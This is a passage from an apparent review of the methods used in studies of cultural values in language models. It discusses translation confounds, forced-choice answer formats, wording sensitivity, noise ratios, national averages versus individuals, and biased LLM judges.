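They then translated the non-English answers into English and asked a judge which culture each one reflected. The judge usually chose the culture linked to the original language. But it had to pick one of six cultures, with no option for "none", so it had to assign a culture even to something like a sleep schedule. The translations may also have kept traces of the original language. Translating English answers into Hindi and back would test for this, because if the judge then called any of them Indian, the translation would be the cause. One supposedly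 neutral question also gives a house price in lakhs, an Indian unit of 100,000, which suggests India whatever language the question is asked in.

Jain and Chopra translated more than 750 CulturalBench questions, which have right answers and cover 29 regions, and gave them to Qwen 3 14B. Accuracy differed between languages by far more than chance would explain, while adding random strings to the questions made no significant difference (p = 0.80). They take this as further evidence that language and culture are entangled in the model. However, the same result would occur if Qwen were just bad at Swahili. If language and culture were entangled, the language that produces the most accurate answers would change with the country, as Ying and colleagues found for China and the United States. Adding random strings also doesn't control for translation errors.

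### Forced choices

Fixed answer options can make a model appear to hold a view that it wouldn't otherwise express. In an experiment from *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), GPT-4o compared the value of lives in pairs of countries. It favoured some nationalities over others on a four-point scale without a neutral option, but when given a neutral option, it chose that every time.

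*Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) compared four formats for asking five models ten questions from the World Values Survey. The models answered as a middle-aged man from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States. They chose from the survey's options in the original or reverse order, took "a clear stance" in their own words, or expressed themselves freely. GPT-4o matched the open answers to the survey options.

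Kabir and colleagues conclude that models align better with a culture when they can answer freely, but their results for English prompts support this only weakly. The average match with the survey, giving partial credit for near misses, was 67% with the original options, 66% with the options reversed and, in the two open formats, 69% with a clear stance and 70% with free expression. An open format scored highest in 10 of 15 combinations of model and country, where chance would give seven or eight. The Bengali figures provide no further evidence, because three of each model's four scores are its English scores shifted one column, apparently by a copying error. The open formats also changed the question. The models had to respond to the claim that abortion is "always justifiable" instead of rating it from 1 to 10.

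The stronger finding is that the format of a question can change a score substantially. Reversing the options cut GPT-4's match with the United States from 74% to 49%. Any survey study can easily run this check, add a neutral option and ask for an open answer. It is harder to decide which format to trust. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, notes that researchers disagree even about whether forced choice inflates or deflates cultural effects. Shen et al. (2025) found that the values they elicited correlated only weakly with the actions models preferred, whichever method they used.

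Forced choice affects factual tests too. In the mythology study, models picked the right god from a list far more often than they could name him without one. Open factual questions can show what a model recalls because its responses can be checked against a known answer, but questions about values have no correct answer to check against.

### Changes in wording

Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 survey questions, changing only the order of the options or whether the model replied with a number or the option's text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answer often moved by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data. A researcher who used only one format could therefore mistake its effect for a cultural difference.

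Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, turned this comparison into a ratio for each model and question:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

One ratio adds the spread of a model's answers over repeated runs to the spread over 30 versions of the instructions, then divides the sum by the spread between models' average answers. Above 1, the noise is larger than the differences a researcher wants to interpret. Across 12 models and ten questions, this happened in 49 of the 117 model-question pairs that could be scored. Making the instructions friendlier or more combative moved one model, Mistral 7B, by up to 2.4 units on a map of countries' values, about as far as some countries are from each other.

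The ratio is deliberately strict because it simply adds the two kinds of noise. With spreads of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, it comes to 1.33, but if the two kinds of noise are independent, they should be combined as $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.5^2} / 0.6$, which gives 0.97. The ratio also describes a single use of the survey, and averaging over many wordings would reduce the noise. Even with this noise, all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place, including four Chinese ones, fell in the self-expression half of the map, where Western countries tend to be. Every prompt was in English, so this result can't show whether another language would move them.

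Two models couldn't be placed because they refused some questions. Llama 3.1 never answered those on abortion and homosexuality, which are among the questions that best separate countries. Leaving out refusals therefore removes some of the most informative questions, so studies need to report refusals separately.

Stable answers can be meaningless too. Hu and colleagues found that Ernie gave calm emotions the top rating in all 100 runs with English prompts. That rating would pass a test of repeatability, but they attribute it to Ernie's training as a cheerful assistant. Rewording also changes answers to factual questions, but researchers can count errors over many wordings because 911 is the wrong emergency number for Japan however the question is worded.

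### A national average is not a person

A model can match a country's average survey answer without matching any individual's answer. If half the people answer 1 on a five-point question and half answer 5, the average is 3, which nobody chose. Comparing the model's answer with individual answers shows this mismatch.

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, did this for ten models and 50,116 people in the European Social Survey, which covers 29 European countries and Israel. For each question, they scored agreement as

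$$A = 1 - \frac{|a_{\text{person}} - a_{\text{model}}|}{R}$$

where $R$ is the number of options, and averaged the scores over all questions. The models agreed more with richer and better-educated people. A person's country explained about as much of the variation in agreement as 15 social characteristics combined, including income, education and religion. Using both explained substantially more, so nationality matters but leaves out a good deal. A model could suit the average German and still give advice at odds with the values of many poorer Germans.

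Even the averages may not be comparable. Wightman and colleagues cite researchers who warn that some World Values Survey scales don't measure the same thing outside rich democracies. They also point out that models have probably seen the survey's questions and published results in training, so a close match between a model's answers and the survey results could come from memorization.

The problem of averages doesn't arise for most factual questions, because the answer is the same across a country. Everyone in Japan, for example, calls the same emergency number. The problem does arise for questions about everyday life, such as what people eat for breakfast, where the "local answer" is only the most common one.

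### Judges that lean the same way

If a judge model also considers individualist advice normal, its scores will be biased in a way that is hard to notice. A second judge won't reveal the bias if it shares it. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, the two judges' scores correlated at 0.58, which shows moderate agreement but not that either was right. If both scored every reply 0.5 too high, correcting the error would remove two-thirds of the average gap of 0.76. Comparisons between languages would be unaffected because the error would cancel out.

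The judges also knew each user's country, and might have scored identical advice differently for a Nigerian and an American. The audit happens to allow a check, because the English dilemmas without a stated country were the same for both. The average scores on these were 4.17 and 4.23, so the judges' knowledge of the country seems to have made little difference there. But the models had no sign that the user was Nigerian in these dilemmas, which account for a third of the replies counted as advice to Nigerians.

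The basic check is to read a sample by hand, which Hu and colleagues didn't do. In *Break the Checkbox*, two of the researchers read 200 open answers and agreed with GPT-4o's reading in about 96% of cases. For the World Values Survey questions, the disagreements were mainly about God, abortion and homosexuality, so high overall agreement can hide disagreement on the questions where values differ most. Readers from the countries concerned would be a better check than the researchers.

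Judges can make mistakes on factual tests too, but their own values have less influence when they only have to find a known answer in a reply, as LocQA's judge did. To study values, researchers can ask people directly instead of using a judge. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) used a representative survey in which people assessed four answers, differing in values such as individualism, to each of 60 everyday prompts. Their assessments show what they want from a model, which a survey of their beliefs can't, but they were judging replies to questions that other people had written.
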